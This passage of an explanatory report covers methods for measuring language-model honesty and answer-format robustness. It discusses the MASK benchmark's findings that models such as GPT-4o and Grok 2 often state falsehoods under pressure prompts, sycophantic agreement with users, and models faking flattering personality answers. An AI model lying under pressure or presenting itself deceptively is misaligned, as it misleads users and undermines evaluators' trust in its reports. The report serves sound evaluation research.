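Llama 3 70B had the highest score of the nine models on the first check and the lowest on the second. A tendency to agree would produce both results, since the model would agree with its own answer and then with the user's objection. Qwen1.5 14B showed the opposite pattern. GPT-4o scored high on both, so a tendency to agree does not explain every model's results.

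A low score on the first check is not necessarily a fault either, because a model that rejects its own bad answer has corrected a mistake. Chern and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistency may come from how language models work rather than from dishonesty, and they did not try to separate the two causes.

### How MASK establishes a belief

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), the benchmark that Ren and colleagues published in 2025, measures belief and statement separately. It has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each one concerns a proposition with a value to fill in, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

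1. The model receives a pressure prompt, which gives it a reason to state something false. It might ask for a press statement or a grant proposal that the truth would undermine.
2. In a neutral setting, the model answers a direct question about the proposition three times. If the proposition is a yes/no matter, it also answers two related questions.
3. A judge model works out which value of the proposition each reply supports, and a program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief.

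If the answers in the second step conflict, the test records "no belief". It puts evasive replies to the pressure prompt in a separate category, and neither result counts as a lie. The test skips the belief questions for one group of examples because the prompt supplies the relevant facts. This group makes up 27% of the private examples, according to Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public ranking of models on the benchmark.

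Asking a model the same question three times detects random guessing better than it detects a bias toward one answer. A model that picks yes or no at random gives three matching answers 25% of the time, while a model that has no information about the subject but answers yes 90% of the time gives three matching answers 73% of the time.

The two related questions can expose a bias toward yes if consistent answers must include both yes and no. Scale Labs gives the example direct question "Can living woolly mammoths be found in the San Diego Zoo?" A model that says yes to this and to "Are woolly mammoths extinct?" has contradicted itself, but one that says yes to this and to "Do any zoos keep living mammoths?" has not. If yes is the consistent answer to every question, a model that says yes 90% of the time passes all five checks 59% of the time. If a yes to the direct question requires a no to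 both related ones, the same model passes less than 1% of the time.

Testers can also change how strict the check is. The public code described in Inspect Evals' *MASK* asks the direct question three times by default. If testers set this number to one, they could no longer use the direct question to detect an unstable belief.

### Models without a stable belief

MASK's honesty score is 100% minus the share of all examples on which the model lies. A model can therefore score well by being honest, by being evasive or by having no stable beliefs. The last two columns of this table follow from the published results:

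| Model | Honest | Lied | Evasive or no belief | Honesty score | Lies as a share of honest statements and lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.0% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 67% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 82% |

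Llama 3.2 1B has the highest honesty score in the published results, but it lied in about half the cases where the test could compare a clear statement with a stable belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B have nearly the same honesty score, although Claude was explicitly honest more than twice as often.

A reader proposed a score that drops the no-belief cases. Ren and colleagues replied that this would remove different examples for each model, which might make comparisons unfair, though they considered both methods equally valid. When they dropped these cases in the paper's appendix, the negative correlation between computing power and honesty weakened. Part of the original correlation therefore arose because small models often had no stable belief to contradict.

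A stricter version of the test runs each pressure prompt ten times and counts a lie if the model lies even once. GPT-4o's lying rate rises from 44.5% to 63.0%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 26.6% to 42.1%. This version also gives the judge ten chances to mistake an honest reply for a lie. If the judge made that mistake 1% of the time, independently on each run, it would wrongly record a lie on nearly 10% of the examples where the model is always honest.

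To validate the test, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o follow-up questions that removed the pressure to lie, and counted a reply that began with "Answer: No" as an admission of lying. The results matched the test's labels in 83.6% of the cases it had marked as honest or lying. That is good evidence that the test detects something real, but the figure should be compared with a baseline of about 67% rather than 50%, because about two-thirds of those cases were lies and a model that always answered "No" would have matched all of the lies.

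### Later MASK scores

Newer models have scored much higher. On the 500 private examples, Scale Labs lists honesty scores of 95.3% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 87.9% for Claude Opus 4, both with reasoning on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82.1% with reasoning and 72.3% without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, from March 2025, scored 55.9%. About 25% to 35% of each model's results were evasive or had no belief, so even Claude Sonnet 4 was explicitly honest on at most about 70% of the examples.

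The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives an honesty score of about 45% for CWM, a coding model from Meta, and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It describes this score as the proportion of honest responses, whereas Ren and colleagues count every response that isn't a lie.

Scores from different sources may not be comparable even when the sources use the same definition. Llama 3.1 405B scored 72.0% in the original paper and 61.4% in Scale Labs' ranking. Developers have also changed the questions. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) used the set of 1,000 questions, but its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) used a modified version. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* has a section on "MASK-Rectified".

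### Prompts that change the belief

Comparing a model's statement with a belief elicited in another conversation assumes that the model holds the same belief in both. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a prompt can change what a model believes. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept claiming to be Qwen when questioned. If a test had established in a neutral setting that the model believed it was Gemini, it would count this claim as a lie.

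Following instructions could also explain this behaviour, but Smith and colleagues found that "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. With that wording, Gemini stopped pretending to be Qwen when they told it to stop role-playing. It also almost always stopped playing the characters in MASK's prompts when told to, which suggests that it had treated them as fiction.

They also asked four Google models a yes/no question about whether they would be likely to encounter MASK's prompts in real use. All except Gemma rated most groups of prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. Because a yes/no question could have suggested that the prompts were artificial, they then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro an open question about who would write such a prompt. It often named AI safety researchers and engineers for MASK's prompts but seldom for the real ones. The two formats gave consistent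 results, although both questions drew attention to where the prompt came from.

Ren and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by leaving out obvious fiction and prompts that presented supposed new evidence. If a model still treats a prompt as a writing exercise, the test measures its willingness to write false statements, which is not quite the same as willingness to deceive a user.

Even when nothing pressures a model to lie, its stated belief can depend on how the tester asks for it. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) compared the probabilities that models gave under two prompts, one of which added that mean squared error would determine their score. For GPT and DeepSeek models, the answers typically differed by at most about 0.11 between prompts, similar to the variation when the prompt stayed the same. For Llama, the difference was 0.22, more than twice its same-prompt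 variation. A shift of that size could lower the stated probability that a claim is true from 60% to 38%.

### The judge's choices and labels

MASK checks only one proposition in each example, so it can miss lies about anything else. Smith and colleagues describe a prompt in which church staff know the building has rodents and a visitor asks whether they are aware of any. The model's reply confirmed that they were, but included made-up reassurances, such as that the rodents stayed well away from the sanctuary. MASK recorded no lie because the proposition was only about whether the staff knew. A judge that read the whole conversation classified the reply as deceptive. Smith and colleagues found low agreement between the two methods, but thought this mattered less for comparing models than for labelling individual replies.

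The judge's answer format can also add errors, as it can when a judge grades facts. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a judge model called Jev on replies from Gemma-2-2B. Jev's F1 for detecting lies about known facts was 0.780 when it followed a version of MASK's procedure that required it to choose among four letters, and 0.978 when it gave a single score instead. The letter procedure did worse because abstentions and wrong letters accumulated over several steps. For example, a judge that reads each reply correctly 97% of the time will read six replies all correctly only 83% of the time.

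Some disagreements between Jev and the reference judge are about what counts as a lie. In the part of MASK where a model continues a user's draft, 11 of Jev's 13 false alarms were replies that extended a false claim already in the draft. Jev treated these replies as asserting the claim, but the reference judge recorded no commitment either way.

The same replies can also get a different score from a different judge. In *ASSERT* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 judged 80% of 120 conversations to be free of deception, while Grok 4.3 gave a figure of 95%. GPT-5.5's figure was 82%, close to Opus's, but of the 36 conversations that Opus or GPT-5.5 flagged, both flagged only 10. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, found that even two versions of their own judge sometimes disagreed. In one case, a model answered a question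 about preparations for a museum gala without mentioning that a prized vase was probably counterfeit. One version of the judge called the reply truthful, while the other version and a human annotator called it deceptive.

### Rating scales and forced choice

A model answering a questionnaire about its own character can also choose whichever answer makes the best impression. Survey designers use forced choice to reduce acquiescence, and it can also limit this problem if both options make the model look equally good.

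In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) tested this on nine models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model played 50 invented people with known levels of five personality traits: agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness. It answered once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression.

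Okada and colleagues presented the same 60 statements in two formats. In one, the model rated each statement from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate", which is close to an agree/disagree scale. In the other, it saw the statements in 30 pairs and indicated which was more accurate, and by how much. They matched the pairs on desirability, using ratings of each trait by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the largest gap within a pair was 0.18 on a nine-point scale.

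The faking score is the average change in a trait score between the two instructions, divided by the standard deviation of that change across the 50 people. All 45 combinations of model and trait shifted significantly in the flattering direction with ratings, but only four shifts were significant with forced choice. When GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated statements under the "good impression" instructions, they described much more agreeable and less neurotic people, but their forced-choice profiles changed far less.

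Forced choice recovered the assigned personalities less accurately than the rating scale did, although most of its correlations with them were still at least 0.50. Forced choice was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it collected 30 answers per questionnaire, while the rating scale collected 60.

This study counted an answer as "honest" if it fitted the invented person, so the results measure self-description and don't show whether a model would tell the truth about the world. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, found that scores on the same five traits did not predict how 11 models behaved, including on an honesty task about stating confidence accurately. Questions about that task predicted behaviour much better, with a correlation of 0.67 when the questions and the task were in the same conversation. The models could then see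 their earlier answers, so some of the correlation may only reflect consistency with those answers.

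## Tests designed to give the same result in every format

A test is format-robust if its result does not depend on the answer format. "Result" can mean any of these:

- Score: a model gets the same percentage in every format.
- Ranking: the models come in the same order in every format.
- Verdicts: a model that gets a question right in one format also gets it right in the others.

### A stable ranking with unstable answers

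Here are three imaginary models that answer the same 100 questions as multiple choice and in free text:

| Model | Right in multiple choice | Right in free text | Right in both | Right in only one format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Y | 70 | 50 | 38 | 44 |
| Z | 60 | 40 | 27 | 46 |

The ranking is the same in both formats, so a customer who only wants the best model could use either. But every model scores 20 points lower in free text, and the two formats often give different verdicts on the same question. A researcher listing the questions that Model X gets wrong would find 20 with multiple choice and 40 with free text, with only 10 on both lists.

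If two formats give the same verdict on every question, their scores must match, and if the scores match for every model, the rankings must match too. But two formats can produce the same ranking with different scores, or the same score with different verdicts. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, had nearly equal yes/no and free-text scores on hard maths problems, but the verdicts differed on about 28% of the problems.

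*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' work, similarly separates two kinds of error. Relative error changes the order of the things being rated. Absolute error also includes shifts that move every rating up or down together, like the 20-point drop in the table.

Changing a test sometimes changes how real models rank. Removing the most revealing pairs from TruthfulQA hardly changed the order of 14 models, but answer matching substantially changed the ranks of several models on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond.

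### Averaging over balanced versions

The simplest design averages a model's score over balanced versions of each question, such as all four rotations of its options or opposite yes/no questions in both answer orders. The versions are balanced so that the model's bias helps its score as often as it hurts it.

Averaging reduces random differences in scores. If rewording a question set typically moves a score by 3 points, the average over nine independent rewordings typically moves by 1 point. Averaging does not remove a systematic difference between formats. Model X averages 70% if half the questions are multiple choice and 75% if three-quarters are, so its average depends on the mix the tester chooses.

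*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) allows averaging only over prompts that measure the same thing and share an answer format. It treats the scoring method as a separate choice and recommends that testers either average over several complete designs or report how much the scoring method changes the result.

### Credit only when every version is right

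An average of 50% could come from a model that always gets the same half of the questions right, or from one that gets every question right half the time. To tell them apart, a tester can give credit for a question only if the model answers every version of it correctly, which extends the paired scoring used for yes/no questions. If the versions are four multiple-choice rotations and two opposite yes/no questions, a model that picks at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all six right.

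In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) applied this rule across answer formats. They started from six multiple-choice benchmarks and kept a question only if at least three of four language models judged that it would work without its options. The models then rewrote each of the 11,842 remaining questions as multiple choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended, with three paraphrases in each format. A tested model counted as solving a question in a format if it got at least two of the three paraphrases right.

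| Model | Solved at least one format | Solved all four | Solved all four, as a share of those solved in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.1% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.0% | 15.3% | 20.7% |
| GLM4-9B | 76.7% | 12.1% | 15.8% |
| GLM4-32B | 89.9% | 26.0% | 28.9% |

The last column makes the models look less consistent than they are, because lucky guesses inflate the first column. A model that guessed independently on every paraphrase would solve 50% of the true/false questions and 16% of the four-option ones, so it would solve 58% of the questions in at least one format. Errors in the rewriting also lower the share solved in all four formats. Human annotators found that 91.7% of a sample of rewrites kept the original answer.

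GLM4-9B solved 62.6% of the questions as true/false, 47.7% as multiple choice, 26.6% as open-ended and 24.8% as fill-in-the-blank. If success in one format were unrelated to success in another, it would have solved only 2% of the questions in all four. It solved six times that many, so success overlaps a good deal across the formats, though partly because some questions are easy in any format.

One weakness of all-correct scoring is that the score depends on how many versions of each question the tester writes. If a model has an independent 97% chance of getting each version right, it earns credit for 89% of questions with four versions and 81% with seven. A model can also lose credit for a question because of one ambiguous version, even if it answers every other version correctly.

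### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, applied all-correct scoring to questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that need the same skill but have different names, clause order or visual details, and may have different answers.

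Each model answered every question six times. If *c* of the six answers are right, the chance that four of them, drawn at random, are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. That gives 100% for six right answers, 33% for five, 7% for four and zero for fewer. The family's score is the product of these figures for its four questions, which estimates the chance of 16 right answers out of 16. A single wrong answer among the 24 therefore cuts a family's score from 100% to 33%.

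The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their family scores averaged 86%. The table compares the family scores with two predictions based on single-try accuracy. One assumes that errors are spread randomly across all answers. The other assumes that a model answers each question either always correctly or always incorrectly.

| Model | Single try | Prediction if errors are random | Prediction if errors always repeat | Actual family score |
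|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 91% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 90% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 88% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 88% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 84% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 69% | 63.0% |

The actual scores are close to those predicted for repeated errors, so most wrong answers came from questions that a model repeatedly got wrong. Occasional errors still mattered, because a single error removes most of a family's score. Across all 18 models tested, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the lost credit to questions that a model never got right and half to questions it sometimes got right.

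Different models often failed on the same variant. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong at least once, while models made few errors on the other three. Questions that look equivalent to a person can evidently differ in difficulty for a model.

The 86% doesn't measure format robustness, because all four questions in a family have the same answer format. It also doesn't estimate reliability in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong. There is no human figure to compare it with either. People got 90.8% of the original questions right on one try, but nobody tested them on the variants or on repeated attempts.

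Most of the errors were about what an image showed. In about 8% of them, the model accepted a false premise or gave the textbook answer to a familiar riddle whose details had changed, which is closer to untruthfulness.

### Consistent and unstable errors

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) distinguishes errors that a model repeats under every prompt, which can spread misconceptions, from answers that change with the prompt, which are closer to guesses. When different prompts give a model about the same accuracy but different answers to individual questions, the paper calls this prompt multiplicity.

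The method tests each multiple-choice question with several prompts and calculates the chance that two prompts, picked at random, lead to the same choice. A question counts as consistent if that chance is at least 80%. With ten prompts, this means at least nine must lead to the same choice. Each question is then classed as consistently right, consistently wrong, or unstable. An inconsistent question counts as unstable even if the benchmark's usual prompt produces the right answer.

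They tested 16 older open models on eight benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, a set of medical questions. These are the results for three of the models:

| Model | TruthfulQA: accuracy | TruthfulQA: questions whose answer changes | Med-HALT: accuracy | Med-HALT: questions whose answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20.1% | 22.9% | 29.0% | 52.3% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33.0% | 21.8% | 34.8% | 60.5% |
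| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 39.3% | 17.1% | 34.6% | 31.0% |

On Med-HALT, the two Llama models had almost the same accuracy, which barely changed from prompt to prompt (standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.2 points). But Llama 2 changed its answer on about twice as many questions as the other model. An evaluator who checked only whether accuracy was stable would have missed this difference.

Ganesh and colleagues found that most errors on TruthfulQA were consistent, as one would expect from a test of popular misconceptions, while many more of the errors on Med-HALT were unstable. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they reordered the solved examples in the prompt for TruthfulQA but the answer options for Med-HALT. Reordering the options may be more disruptive.

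Several common methods for detecting hallucinations use a model's uncertainty as a warning sign. In this study, they were generally better at separating consistent answers from unstable ones than right answers from wrong ones, so such methods are likely to miss a misconception that the model repeats with confidence.

### One ability plus an effect for each format

Instead of averaging the formats or requiring success in all of them, a tester can estimate how much each one raises or lowers the score. The usual tool is item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. In a simple version, the log-odds that a model answers a question correctly are

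log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b + f,

where P is the probability of a right answer, θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and f is the effect of the format. For yes/no questions, the tester can add a term λ when the right answer is yes and subtract it when the right answer is no. A positive λ is a yes-bias.

Here are three more imaginary models, on questions with a difficulty of zero:

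| Model | Multiple choice | Log-odds | Free text | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 88% | 2 | 50% | 0 |
| Q | 73% | 1 | 27% | −1 |
| R | 73% | 1 | 50% | 0 |

An f of +1 for multiple choice and −1 for free text fits P and Q exactly, with abilities of 1 and 0. Their scores drop by different amounts (38 and 46 points), but their log-odds both fall by 2. R doesn't fit because its log-odds fall by only 1, so it needs a separate format effect. Its "ability" of 0.5 is only an average over the two formats, and adding a third format could change it.

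These quantities can be estimated only from overlapping data:

- The same questions have to appear in more than one format. Otherwise, a hard format looks the same as a set of hard questions.
- At least some models have to answer in more than one format. Otherwise, a format effect looks the same as a difference in ability.
- Yes has to be the right answer to some yes/no questions and no to others. Otherwise, λ looks like ability.
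- The tester has to fix two zero points, for example by making the difficulties average zero and the format effects add up to zero. Otherwise, raising every ability and every difficulty by the same amount would change nothing, and neither would raising every ability and lowering every format effect by the same amount.

Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, combined two public collections of MMLU results. One records the probability that a model gives to the correct option, and the other records only whether its answer was right. Their statistical model assumed that both kinds of record would have the same average, so it included no format effect. Just 22 of the 6,544 language models appear in both collections, but that overlap was enough to show that the assumption was wrong. The estimated abilities of those 22 models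 tended to be higher from the right-or-wrong records.

Much of the difference comes from how the score is defined. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 60% on every question scores 60% if the score is its average probability, but 100% if the score is how often its most probable option is correct. When Takayama and Shimizu converted the probabilities into choices this way, the two collections agreed much more closely. They warn that fitting both kinds of data on one scale doesn't prove that the two kinds measure the same thing.

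In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a larger statistical model for multiple choice alone, using 189 language models and 31,554 questions, including some from TruthfulQA. It estimates each language model's ability together with its preference for each option position, how concentrated its probabilities are, and which positions it defaults to when a question is too hard. It predicted with 84.0% accuracy whether unseen answers would be right, compared with 82.3% for the best simpler model.

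They offer this as an alternative that takes less computation than asking every question in several orders. But if every model sees the options in the same order, a shared preference for A looks much like a set of unusually attractive options at A. Asking some of the questions in other orders would help separate the two. Estimating an average preference also can't correct individual verdicts, as Ok and colleagues found when they divided out letter preferences and the flip rate stayed the same.

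### The cost in model calls

A tester could ask a four-option question in every rotation of its options, in free text, and as a yes/no question in two polarities, such as "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and "Is it false that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" A fuller design would ask about each of the four options in both polarities, with "yes" first in half the prompts and "no" first in the other half.

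| | Basic design | Fuller design |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, four rotations | 4 | 4 |
| Yes/no | 2 | 16 |
| Free text | 1 | 1 |
| Grading the free text with a judge model | 1 | 1 |
| *Total calls per question* | *8* | *22* |
| *Total with six runs of everything* | *48* | *132* |

A test with 1,000 questions would therefore need 8,000 calls in the basic design, compared with 1,000 for ordinary multiple choice.

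A tester who needs only an average score over all versions can estimate it with far fewer calls and less grading by asking each question in one randomly chosen version. This takes about 1,000 calls plus some grading. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) describes PromptEval, a method that fits an item response model to a small share of the combinations of question and prompt. PromptEval estimated how scores vary over prompts more accurately than simple averages did.

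Checking whether the verdicts agree requires several versions of each question, but a sample of questions is enough. Running 200 questions through the basic design takes 1,600 calls. If the verdict changes on 30% of the questions, the standard error of that figure is about 3 percentage points.

### Whether one number should cover every format

A single format-robust score makes sense only if the formats measure the same ability. Recognising a true statement is a different task from producing one, so a difference between formats may reflect a real difference in the model's abilities, which an average would hide. A training experiment by Liu, Zheng and colleagues supports this. Extra training on multiple choice raised GLM4-9B's multiple-choice accuracy from 47.7% to 53.2%, but the share of questions it solved in all four formats stayed at 12.1%. Training on all four formats raised that share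 to 19.6%.

Psychologists have a standard check for this problem, the multitrait-multimethod design, which *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) adapts for language models. A tester measures at least two abilities, each with at least two methods, and compares the correlations. Suppose that, across many models, multiple-choice truthfulness scores correlate at 0.4 with free-text truthfulness scores and at 0.7 with multiple-choice arithmetic scores. The multiple-choice truthfulness test would then reflect skill at multiple choice more than truthfulness.

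*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) likewise recommends showing that measures of the same ability correlate and that the correlations distinguish one ability from another. High correlations alone are weak evidence, because larger models tend to do better at everything.

In recent work on measurement, researchers disagree about how to handle results that differ between formats. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes replacing the single score with a profile, because one model can be more accurate than another but easier to sway. The argument is conceptual, and the paper doesn't test it on answer formats.

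In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) review 445 benchmarks and treat format mainly as a source of error. They recommend measuring how format requirements affect the results and separately testing the ability to follow them. But they also ask developers to justify a benchmark by its relevance to real applications, and note that multiple choice rarely resembles real use. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 18.5% used multiple choice alone, and only 53.4% came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to.

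The intended use of a model can determine which format differences a test should remove. A program that checks whether a source supports a claim has to answer yes or no, so its yes/no score matters most, along with its hit and false-alarm rates. A chatbot mostly writes free text, and its users never see lettered options, so a preference for the letter A is only a nuisance. Its yes-bias still matters, because users also ask it whether things are true.

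When a system has several uses, a tester can weight the score for each format by how often that format occurs. If 70% of users' questions call for free text and 30% for a yes or no, a model that scores 60% on free-text questions and 80% on yes-or-no questions gets 66% overall. This score estimates how often users get a right answer, but it can change with the mix of questions even if the model stays the same.
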